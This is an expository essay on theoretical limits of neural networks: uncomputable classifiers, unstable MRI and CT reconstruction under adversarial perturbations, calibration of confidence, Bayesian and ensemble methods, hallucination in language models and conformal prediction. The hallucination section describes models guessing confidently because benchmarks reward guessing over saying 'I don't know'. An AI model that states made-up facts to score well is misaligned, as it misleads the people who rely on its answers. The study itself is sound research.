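A real number is computable if some program, given any k, returns a fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of it. A function f is computable if a single program can use such approximations of any allowed input x to approximate f(x) to any requested precision. The program can use approximations of x as precise as it needs, but it must return each answer after using finitely many of them.

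No machine can compute even a simple classifier that labels a pixel "bright" if its brightness x is at least 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, if the machine can read x only through approximations, however accurate. Suppose x is exactly 0.5 and every approximation the machine receives is 0.5. It must eventually answer "bright", because "dark" would be wrong and running forever would give no answer. Suppose it does so after reading x to within 2⁻²⁰. The approximations it has received are equally valid for x = 0.5 − 2⁻²¹, so it would also answer "bright" for that pixel, which is dark.

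Reading the code of the program that supplies the approximations doesn't help. For any program M, let x be 0.5 if M runs forever and 0.5 − 2⁻ⁿ if M stops at step n. We can approximate x to within 2⁻ᵏ by running M for k steps. But x is dark exactly when M stops, so a machine that classified all such numbers would solve the halting problem, which no machine can do.

The problem arises only at x = 0.5. For any other x, the machine can keep requesting more precise approximations until it can determine whether x is above or below 0.5. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a precision of 2⁻²⁰ is enough for all but about four inputs in a million.

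### Two kinds of failure

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) defines a Type 1 failure as a problem that has no computable solver. It proves that a classifier is computable exactly when each of its classes is semi-decidable, which means that some machine eventually confirms every member of the class but may run forever on other inputs. The dark pixels form such a class, but the bright ones don't, because no machine can confirm that a pixel with a value of exactly 0.5 is bright.

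It follows that if pixel values can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, a computable image classifier must give every image the same label. Adding a class for "none of these" doesn't help, since that class has a boundary too. Boche and colleagues also state that a classifier is never computable if two of its classes come arbitrarily close together. This is too broad, because a machine can separate the numbers below 0.5 from those above it, which come arbitrarily close, as long as 0.5 is not an allowed input.

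In Type 2 failure, a computable solver exists but no algorithm can learn it from data. Theorem 3.7 of the same paper fixes an architecture with at least three units in the first layer, a common activation function such as ReLU, a number of examples n and a distance ε. Every learning algorithm then fails on some network Φ with computable weights. Given any n error-free examples of Φ, the algorithm returns weights more than ε away from those of every network that computes the same function as Φ, so it never finds exactly the right function.

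A low, steep bump shows how this can happen. Three ReLU units can produce one with a height of one millionth and sides of slope 1,000. Its training examples almost match those of the zero function. A computable learner's output must depend continuously on its data, so if the bump is low enough, the learner returns nearly the same weights as it would for the zero function. But a steep slope needs large weights, so by making the bump steeper as well as lower, we can put the right weights as far from the returned ones as we like.

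In practice this hardly matters, because a learner that returned the zero function would be wrong by at most a millionth. Boche and colleagues prove that Type 2 failure disappears on the training data once we accept any fixed error above zero. If the weights also have a known bound, the guarantee extends to small balls around the training inputs. The method in their proof works through a list of all possible networks, so it is not a practical way to train one. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves a related limit, that no algorithm can always find the weights that minimise the loss of a shallow network. This result also concerns the weights and not the function they produce.

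### An offset too small to detect

Bastounis and colleagues proved their theorem on fixed architectures using points with alternating labels and a tiny offset δ that reveals the label. They used similar points for a result about algorithms that may request the training points to any precision. For each point, the algorithm must report the output of a network of given size that minimises, or nearly minimises, the training loss.

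Theorem 3.4 requires the number of training points to be at least three times the product of (width + 1) over the hidden layers, which is 303 for one hidden layer of 100 units. The loss must be such that any network with a loss of at most ε has outputs within ε̂ of the labels, where ε̂ is below 1/2. Then for every algorithm, including randomised ones, and every probability p below 1/2, there are training sets for which a minimising network exists but the algorithm's report is wrong by at least

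1/4 − 3ε̂/4

with probability greater than p. For ε̂ = 0.1 this is 0.175, on labels of 0 and 1.

As in the earlier theorem, some network of the given size can fit every label if δ is positive, but if δ is zero, every such network misses at least one label by 1/2 or more. The correct reports in these two cases are far apart, but the algorithm must eventually give an answer, and it cannot distinguish zero from an extremely small positive δ. The argument does not depend on local minima.

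The obstacle behind the theorem is deciding whether the architecture can fit the data at all. Bastounis and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing that such networks provably exist but that no algorithm can compute them, which makes it sound stronger than it is. If δ were guaranteed to be positive, an algorithm could read finer approximations until the offset appeared and then build a network that fits. A program that simply returns the correct labels can also fail only on training sets that no network of the given size can fit.

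### Scans with false or missing details

MRI and CT scanners pose a related problem because, to save time, they often take fewer measurements than the image has pixels. The measurements are y = Ax + e, where x is the image, A is a known matrix with fewer rows than columns, and e is noise. Many images fit the same measurements. Compressed sensing, the standard approach before deep learning, picks one that is sparse (mostly zeros when written in a suitable way), usually by minimising ‖x‖₁, the sum of the absolute values. Neural networks instead learn from earlier scans what images tend to look like.

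Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, ran three tests on six such networks. They searched for tiny perturbations that changed the reconstruction as much as possible. They also added small but visible details, such as card symbols or the words "CAN U SEE IT", and varied the number of measurements. The table shows their results.

| Network | Type of scan | Tiny perturbation | Small added detail | More measurements |
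|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | MRI, heart | Severe errors | Kept | Better image |
| AUTOMAP | MRI, brain | Severe errors | Kept | Not possible |
| MRI-VN | MRI, knee | Severe errors | Partly lost | No improvement |
| Med 50 | CT | Moderate errors | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | CT | – | Lost | Much worse image |
| DAGAN | MRI, brain | – | Blurred | Worse image |

A doctor would dismiss the worst of these images as faulty, but some smaller perturbations, invisible to the eye, produced structures that were hard to recognise as false. Compressed sensing handled the same perturbed scans well, but the comparison favours it because the perturbations were chosen to fool the networks. According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Darestani and colleagues later found that traditional methods based on ‖x‖₁ are also sensitive to perturbations.

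False details also occur without an attacker. Colbrook's slides, *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, show a case from a 2020 competition in which a network drew a blood vessel that did not exist. The 2025 review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* describes such errors as inevitable in many cases, but recommends similar caution with conventional methods of speeding up scans.

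*Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) responds to the experiments with a hybrid method called ACID. A network produces a first image, and a compressed-sensing step refines it. The program then calculates what the scanner would have measured for this image, and the network turns the difference from the real measurements into a correction. After several rounds, ACID recovered text that Ell 50 and DAGAN had lost, and it withstood perturbations that distorted their images.

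To explain why the rounds converge, Wu and colleagues assume that the network's error is always smaller than the image it is reconstructing. If the error is at most half as large, ten rounds reduce the part that the scanner can detect to about a thousandth. An error that doesn't affect the measurements leaves no difference for further rounds to correct. Wu and colleagues expect a well-trained network to keep such errors small, but this isn't guaranteed.

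### How many digits an algorithm can guarantee

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, asked whether an algorithm can produce a network that solves the minimisation problems of compressed sensing. They first proved that suitable networks always exist. But for every K ≥ 3 and every L, there is a class of problems for which all of the following hold:

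- *K digits.* No algorithm produces a network with an error of at most 10⁻ᴷ on every problem in the class, and no randomised algorithm does so with a probability above 1/2.
- *K − 1 digits.* An algorithm exists, but there is no limit to the amount of training data it may need.
- *K − 2 digits.* An algorithm exists that needs only L items of training data.

"Training data" here includes increasingly precise approximations of the same matrix and measurements, so more training data does not necessarily require more scans.

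A two-pixel image shows where the first barrier comes from. Suppose the scanner's only measurement is x₁ + c·x₂ = 1. If c is slightly below 1, the image with the smallest ‖x‖₁ is (1, 0). If c is slightly above 1, it is (0, 1/c), which is almost (0, 1). An algorithm that cannot distinguish c from 1 has to choose some image, and every image is at least about 0.7 away from one of these two. If the measurement is 0.0015 instead of 1, the unavoidable error shrinks to about 0.00106. The algorithm then cannot guarantee three correct digits, but it can guarantee two, because even an entirely black image has an error of only about 0.0015.

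More computing power doesn't help, because the algorithm lacks information about c. The theorem holds even for machines that can solve the halting problem, as *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* points out. The usual warning signs are also absent, since the condition numbers (standard measures of a problem's sensitivity) are at most 1 throughout the class.

Colbrook reports tests on specially constructed problems with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. The errors of two kinds of network were 0.26 and 0.30 for K = 1, 0.0026 and 0.0030 for K = 3, and 0.0000015 and 0.0000030 for K = 6. The networks were accurate to K − 1 digits but not to K, and more precise input data made no difference. This limit would matter for a medical scan if K = 1, because the networks would not get even one digit right, but not if K = 6, because they would get five.

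The positive result avoids such ties by restricting the matrix A. Suppose an image has three pixels and the scanner measures x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃. These measurements stay the same only if all three pixels change by the same amount. Two different images that each have a single bright pixel never differ in this way, so the measurements distinguish them. The general condition, called the robust null space property, ensures that clearly different sparse images have clearly different measurements.

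For matrices with this property, Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs networks called FIRENETs. The number of layers is proportional to n, and the error is at most a constant times

δ + e⁻ⁿ

where δ now combines the noise with the image's distance from being sparse. Suitable random MRI sampling patterns have the property with high probability. In tests, a FIRENET stayed stable under the kind of attack that had defeated AUTOMAP. Its layers carry out the steps of an optimisation method derived from the matrix A, so the guarantee does not extend to a network that learned its weights from earlier scans.

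### Rounding and ideal analogue machines

Quantisation, which restricts inputs and weights to evenly spaced values, also avoids the problem. A bounded set of inputs is then finite, so a machine can compute any classifier on it by looking up the answer in a table. For 28 × 28 images with 256 grey levels, the table would need about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ entries, but a classifier with a finite table is computable however large the table is.

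Boche and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can learn networks with whole-number weights well enough to reproduce any training set exactly. For each such network, the algorithm can recover the whole function from some data set. This second guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because whoever picks the examples could encode the weights in the digits of an input.

Choosing a faithful quantisation is not computable in general. If we round brightness to the nearest tenth, 0.46 becomes 0.5 and changes from dark to bright, while 0.44 becomes 0.4 and stays dark. No machine can decide for every real number whether rounding preserves the class, since it would again have to detect exact boundaries. This difficulty arises only if the correct label depends on the exact brightness of the scene. It does not arise if people choose the label by looking at the digital image, because the brightness values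 in that image are already rounded.

The Blum–Shub–Smale (BSS) machine, a mathematical model of an idealised analogue computer, stores, adds, multiplies and compares real numbers exactly, so it can compute the brightness classifier with one comparison. *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2024) compares it with the Turing machine on basis pursuit, the problem of finding the image with the smallest ‖x‖₁ whose measurements are within ε of the observed ones. No Turing machine solves all such problems for a fixed ε between 0 and 1/4, but a BSS machine does if the images are real-valued. However, a BSS machine cannot compute square roots, which a Turing machine can approximate as closely as desired.

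The same paper connects computability with legal demands for algorithmic transparency, meaning that people can see which factors determined a decision. Its minimum requirement is that a result depend only on the input and not on how the machine represents it. For example, the result should be the same whether the machine receives 0.5 as 0.5000… or as 0.4999…. A Turing machine can solve a problem transparently in this sense exactly when the problem is computable, and the same holds for BSS machines. This is a very weak kind of transparency. A machine can compute the scores of a ReLU network with computable weights to any precision, so such a network always permits transparency in this sense, even if nobody can explain its scores.

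### Does reliable AI need new hardware?

Boche and colleagues conclude that a shift towards partly analogue computing "seems inevitable", for reasons of both trustworthiness and energy. The theorems give little support to the claim about trustworthiness. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) themselves note in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* that the BSS machine's advantage depends on exact inputs and that the barriers return when inputs are approximate. If a sensor's error can be as large as 0.001, comparing its reading exactly with 0.5 may not show whether the true brightness is above or below 0.5.

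Real analogue devices also add their own noise. A device accurate to one part in a thousand has about ten binary digits of precision, while ordinary double-precision arithmetic has 53. According to the 2024 paper, nobody knows whether a device close to the BSS model can be built.

The theorems also concern the worst inputs, which are exact ties or extremely close to ties. Extra digital precision makes undecided cases rarer. Ties can arise by design, such as when a scanner treats two pixels identically, which makes c exactly 1 in the two-pixel example. But then (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same measurement, so no computer of any kind can determine which is the true image.

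Today's networks fail under much larger changes, such as eight brightness levels, where digital rounding is not the problem. The 2022 paper acknowledges that its barriers may have nothing to do with these instabilities. The theorems rule out a digital algorithm with a guarantee for every real-valued input. Restricting the problem (as with FIRENETs), accepting a small error, or letting the system decline to answer can restore a guarantee on ordinary computers.

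### Systems that can say "I don't know"

Boche and colleagues prove that if the true classifier is not computable and the inputs form a connected set, no machine can flag exactly those inputs on which a digital classifier fails. They infer that digital hardware cannot support programs that recognise when they need help. That inference goes too far, because a useful flag need not be exact. A program could read the brightness to within 2⁻²⁰, answer if the reading is more than 2⁻²⁰ from 0.5, and otherwise ask for help. It would never give a wrong answer and would ask for help only when the brightness is within 2⁻¹⁹ of 0.5. Near 0.5, whether it answers can depend on which approximation of the brightness it receives, so it would not count as transparent in the sense above.

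Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues reach a related conclusion in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024). They call an AI trustworthy if it never answers incorrectly, and say it reasons consistently if it can handle equivalent descriptions of the same problem. They prove that for some problems, including some in basic arithmetic, any AI that reasons consistently and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, while an AI that does not reason consistently can get the same problems right. A trustworthy AI that reasons consistently must therefore sometimes say "I don't know".

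For the brightness classifier, the wording of a question can determine how hard it is to answer. Comparing 0.5 or 0.5 − 2⁻ⁿ with the threshold is trivial if the number is written in ordinary notation, but the task includes the halting problem if any program that approximates the number also counts as a description of it. Infinitely many errors may still be a tiny share of the questions people ask, and the theorem does not bound that share.

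In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Panigrahy and Sharan define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. It is trusted if people assume it is safe, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it always matches or exceeds human ability. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be all three.

The argument resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. Let P be a program that queries the system about whether P will stop. If the system answers "yes", P runs forever, and if it answers "no" or abstains, P stops. Either "yes" or "no" would be false, so a safe system abstains, and P stops. A person who trusts the system can follow this proof and correctly answer "yes", but if the system gave that answer, P would run forever.

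The person succeeds only because P consults the system and not the person. A second AI that trusted the first could give the same proof, and the person would fail in the same way on a program that consulted them. The theorem therefore rules out AGI under a very strict definition, but it does not show that people reason better in general. The definition of safety is also easy to satisfy, since a system that abstains on every question never makes a false claim.

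## Why a network's stated confidence is unreliable

A system that should sometimes answer "I don't know" needs a measure of its own uncertainty. Image classifiers attach a percentage to every answer, but they compute it by applying a formula to the class scores, and the formula alone does not ensure that the percentage matches how often the network is right. The network that labelled Thomas Bayes a mosque, for example, gave that answer a score of 97.48%.

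### From scores to percentages

The formula is called softmax. If the class scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the confidence in class i is

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The results are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities do. At the input (0, 1), the small network with two inputs has scores of 3 and 8, so its confidence in class 2 is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. Doubling both scores raises that confidence to 99.995% without changing the prediction. We therefore can't tell from a network's accuracy how large its scores should be.

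Training gives some reason to trust the percentages. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the right class, and with unlimited data its expected value is lowest when the percentages equal the true probabilities. But with limited data, a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still reduce its loss by enlarging its scores, which raises its confidence. In the example, if class 2 is right, doubling the scores cuts the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005.

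A classifier is calibrated if, for every p, a share p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are right. To measure this, one sorts n test predictions into bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (number in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 80 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 percentage points, and in a test of 1,000 predictions this bin adds one point to the expected calibration error (ECE). If the true accuracy were 90%, the standard error would be 3 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance. With only ten predictions in the bin, the standard error would be 9.5 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

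A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. One that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" with 10% confidence has an ECE of zero, because a tenth of the images are cats. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. If a network is 90% confident on equal numbers of daytime and night-time photographs, and gets 100% of the daytime ones and 80% of the night-time ones right, its average accuracy matches its confidence and the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

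### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the networks of the time were much too confident. On CIFAR-100, a network with 110 layers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an old design with five layers. Calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider, and when training penalised large weights less, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown the cause. Late in the training of one network, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the test loss rose because the network's probability estimates were getting worse.

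Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a number T, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out images, before applying softmax. In a two-class problem, 90% confidence corresponds to a lead of 2.20 in score and 80% to a lead of 1.39, so T = 1.58 would correct the bin above. Dividing by T doesn't change the order of the classes, so the accuracy stays the same.

Fitting this single number reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ImageNet network from 5.5% to 1.9%. A more flexible correction with 10,100 parameters, fitted to only 5,000 images, raised the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out images come from the same distribution as the images the network is later used on.

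Greater accuracy need not make a network overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, particularly transformers and other networks without convolutions. Within the same family, however, larger networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones. More training data did not explain the better calibration. One network's ECE after temperature scaling stayed at about 1.9% when the number of pretraining images increased from 1.3 million to 300 million.

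### Certainty far from the data

A network that is well calibrated on a test set can still be overconfident on inputs unlike any in it. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that a ReLU network's confidence in its answer approaches 100% along nearly every straight line leading away from the origin.

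A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions and is affine on each. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The points αx form a ray, which cannot leave a convex region and later return to it, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region for good. There the score of class k is

α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ lists the slopes for class k in that region and aₖ is a constant. Let k be the class with the largest vₖ · x. Its lead over any other class l is α(vₖ − vₗ) · x + aₖ − aₗ, which grows without limit. The confidence is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes, so it tends to 1.

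The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, which is practically always true of trained networks, and it excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie. The small network has no biases, so its scores at (0, α) are 3α and 8α. Its confidence rises from 62% at α = 0.1 to 99.3% at α = 1 and 99.99997% at α = 3. Temperature scaling only delays this rise: with T = 2, the network reaches the same confidence at twice the distance from the origin.

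Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but the construction often works on them too. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by α until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which typically required an α of about 8. When they moved the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. The network was also 80% confident on average about photographs of house numbers, although they fit none of its ten classes.

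The researchers then added noise images to the training data and penalised the highest confidence that an attack could find near each one. On noise altered by such an attack, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 100% to 11%, close to the minimum of 10%, and its accuracy on real test images did not suffer. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, it was still 76%, so training on noise had not taught the network to recognise when objects were unfamiliar. The theorem still holds for the new network, which became 99.9% confident when the noise was multiplied by about 45.

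### Averaging over networks

A single network gives no indication of how differently another network might answer after fitting the same data equally well. Bayesian deep learning addresses this by treating the weights θ as uncertain. One starts with a prior distribution p(θ) and updates it on the data D by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The result is called the posterior. The prediction is the average of the softmax outputs of many networks whose weights are drawn from it.

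Comparing the average of several networks' predictions with the individual predictions can separate two sources of doubt. If two networks each give 50% to each of two classes, both predictions indicate that the picture is ambiguous, and more training data may not change that. This doubt is called aleatoric uncertainty and comes from noise in the data. If one network instead gives the first class 99% and the other gives the second class 99%, the average is still 50%, but the doubt comes from epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance about the weights, which more data can reduce. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 1 bit in both cases. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions leaves 0 bits in the first case and 0.92 in the second. This difference is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network.

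If the true weights were drawn from the prior, exact Bayesian averages would be perfectly calibrated on average over such draws. Nobody has reason to believe that a prior over millions of weights meets this condition, and nobody can compute the exact averages, because p(D) is an integral over all possible weights. Hartmann and Richter describe two approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples by simulating a physical system, approaches the true posterior but is too slow for the largest networks. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often one that treats all weights as independent, and gives no guarantee that the two are close. When a Bayesian network performs badly, it can be hard to tell whether the prior or the approximation is the cause.

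### A little uncertainty in the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that uncertainty about the last layer alone can keep the confidence below 1 far from the data. They consider two classes and a single score, whose sign decides the class. If the last layer's weights follow a Gaussian distribution, the score has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and averaging over the weights gives a confidence of about 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)), where

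z = m / √(1 + πs²/8)

Far along a ray, m and s both grow in proportion to α, so z levels off at about 1.6 times the ratio of m to s. Suppose m = 5α, as for the lead in the small network, and s = 4α. The confidence is then 86% at α = 1 and never exceeds 88%. If s is only α, however, the limit is 99.97%, which does little to correct the overconfidence. The theorem guarantees some limit below 1, but how far below depends on the assumed uncertainty in the weights.

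Kristiadi and colleagues centre the Gaussian on the trained weights and derive its spread from the curvature of the loss there, a method called the Laplace approximation. It needs no retraining and, in the two-class formula, leaves every predicted class unchanged. On strongly magnified noise, it lowered the average confidence of a two-class CIFAR-10 network from 98.9% to 50.6%, but it also lowered confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. The noise test favours the method, because the researchers chose the width of the prior partly by rewarding low confidence on noise, and a wider prior lowers confidence everywhere.

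The proof covers only two classes, and the experimental results with ten classes are mixed. The last-layer method reduced confidence on magnified noise to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 but left it at 99.9% for MNIST digits. A version that treats all layers as uncertain, which requires more computation, reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6%.

### Confidence when the data shift

Deep ensembles avoid choosing a prior over the weights. They average the softmax outputs of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. By the theorem of Hein and colleagues, the confidence of each ReLU network in the ensemble approaches 100% far from the data, so the ensemble's confidence approaches the share of networks that predict the most common class. If three of five networks agree, this share is 60%, but if all five make the same mistake, it is 100%.

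Distribution shift is a more realistic test than magnified noise. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, to test photographs, each at five strengths. The table gives the ECE in per cent over these 80 altered test sets. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the sets exceeded. Dropout here means averaging many predictions, each made with random units switched off.

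| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Variational inference, last layer | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| Variational inference, many layers | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Dropout, many layers | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
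| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Ensembles performed best under strong corruption. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, and a single network with twice as many filters per layer did not match the ensemble. The last-layer method barely helped, unlike in the work of Kristiadi and colleagues, who used a different approximation and mostly different tests. Temperature scaling lost much of its advantage as the corruption grew. In predicting ad clicks, it worsened calibration under shift, raising the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. The ensemble did not improve calibration on this task either, with a median ECE of 10.0%.

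Ensembles, the best method, can still fail badly on unfamiliar classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture of these and 60 others. Fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right, even with ensembles.

Minderer and colleagues found that calibration deteriorated more slowly under corruption in transformers than in most older architectures. They also found that larger networks were better calibrated than smaller ones on shifted data, but worse calibrated on ordinary data. Ovadia and colleagues had earlier found that a method's calibration on ordinary test data did not reliably predict its calibration under shift. But when Minderer and colleagues compared architectures instead of methods, those best calibrated on ordinary images were also best calibrated on a range of shifted ones. These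 findings cover particular kinds of shift, and no theorem extends them to others.

### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models also use softmax to give each possible next token a probability. Even if these probabilities closely match the training text, a model can produce a fluent false statement, known as a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by comparing writing true statements with recognising them.

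They start with a base model, which has learned to imitate a collection of text and has had no further training. Suppose the collection contains no errors. Let V be the set of valid statements the model could produce and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. We can turn the model into a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. We test the judge on a mixture, half of it drawn from the same source as the training text and half drawn evenly from E. If it misjudges a share m of the mixture, the probability that the model produces an error is at least

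2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the shares of training text and of the model's own output that the judge accepts.

To prove the bound, suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share a of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces them with a total probability of at least a. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects a share b of the valid text. The model must then put a probability of at least b − δ on rejected statements. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of this, and rejected errors account for at least b − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the probabilities of the accepted and rejected errors gives the bound, because a + b = 2m.

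The argument requires δ to be small. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the two shares differed, rescaling the probabilities of all accepted statements would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ calibration, but this condition is weaker than the one defined above and concerns how often statements occur in text.

Their clearest case is facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can do no better than guess among 365 dates or decline to answer. The share of training examples whose question appears only once, the singleton rate, estimates how often a new question will be one that the training text never answered. With probability at least 99%, the error rate is at least

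singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

for N training examples. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, one should expect at least 20% errors. With δ = 0, the theorem itself guarantees 18% for 100 million examples, 7.7% for a million and nothing for 10,000.

The theorem assumes that the facts are random and independent, that each can be written in only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. Errors in the training text would probably make matters worse. An earlier version by Kalai and Vempala defined truth oddly. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, it counts as a fact anything the source of the training text could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 theorem avoids this by allowing any division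 of statements into valid ones and errors.

The bound also does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors if the database is right. The bound allows this because the program's δ is large, since it declines far more often than the training text does. Further training could make a language model decline more often too, but it can also damage calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may behave differently.

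Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods survive further training because of the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

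"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and scoring 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. For t = 0.75 the formula gives a deduction of 3 points, though the paper prints 2. A model that is 60% sure then loses 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure gains 0.2. Answering raises the expected score exactly when the model's confidence exceeds t. Testers could also compare a model's accuracy at several thresholds, which would measure its calibration without asking it for percentages.

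This part of the paper makes an argument about incentives but does not measure how many false statements the scoring causes. Developers can penalise wrong answers during training whatever the public tests reward. Changing the scores also cannot make a model's 75% confidence estimates accurate. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

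## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called the set's coverage. This guarantee holds even if the network's confidence percentages are unreliable. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed the idea in the late 1990s, and Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the simplest version, split conformal prediction, in 2002. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves conformal prediction's main properties.

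### A threshold from 99 examples

Suppose we have a trained image classifier and 99 labelled images that played no part in its training. For an error level α of 10%, split conformal prediction has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits an image badly, such as 1 minus the network's confidence in that label.
2. Compute the score of the right label for each of the n = 99 held-out images, called the calibration set.
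3. Sort these scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold q is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new image, return every label whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.85, the set contains every label with a confidence of at least 15%. If the network assigns an image 70% confidence for "cat", 20% for "dog" and 10% for "fox", the set is {cat, dog}. If it assigns 97% to "cat", the set contains only that label.

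The proof requires the 99 calibration images and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable. If no two scores are tied, the score of the new image's right label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. That score is at most q exactly when no more than 89 calibration scores lie below it, which means its rank is 90 or lower. This happens with probability 90/100, so the coverage is exactly 90%. Ties can only raise the coverage. For other values of n, rounding up the position can push the coverage above the target, but by no more than 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties.

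The proof does not depend on how the network works, so the guarantee applies to the network that was actually trained, even if its weights are secret and its confidence is badly calibrated. The size of the sets matters as much as their coverage, because a poor network needs larger sets to reach the same coverage. If a ten-class network's confidences were random numbers unrelated to the image, each label would have a 90% chance of passing the threshold, and the average set would contain nine of the ten labels.

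The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Once we have drawn 99 images and fixed the threshold, the coverage on future images is fixed too, but it varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points and is below 90% for almost half of them. With 999 images, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. A stricter threshold, the 95th smallest of 99 scores, reduces the chance of drawing a calibration set with coverage below 90% to about 2.5%, provided the images are independent draws.

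### Coverage for each patient

Coverage is also an average over inputs. If a group makes up 10% of all cases, a method with 90% coverage could miss the right answer for every member of that group and never miss it for anyone else. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for no patient under 25.

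Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can give this guarantee for every possible data distribution. If the inputs vary continuously and the answer is a number, any method that did so would have to predict ranges with infinite expected length.

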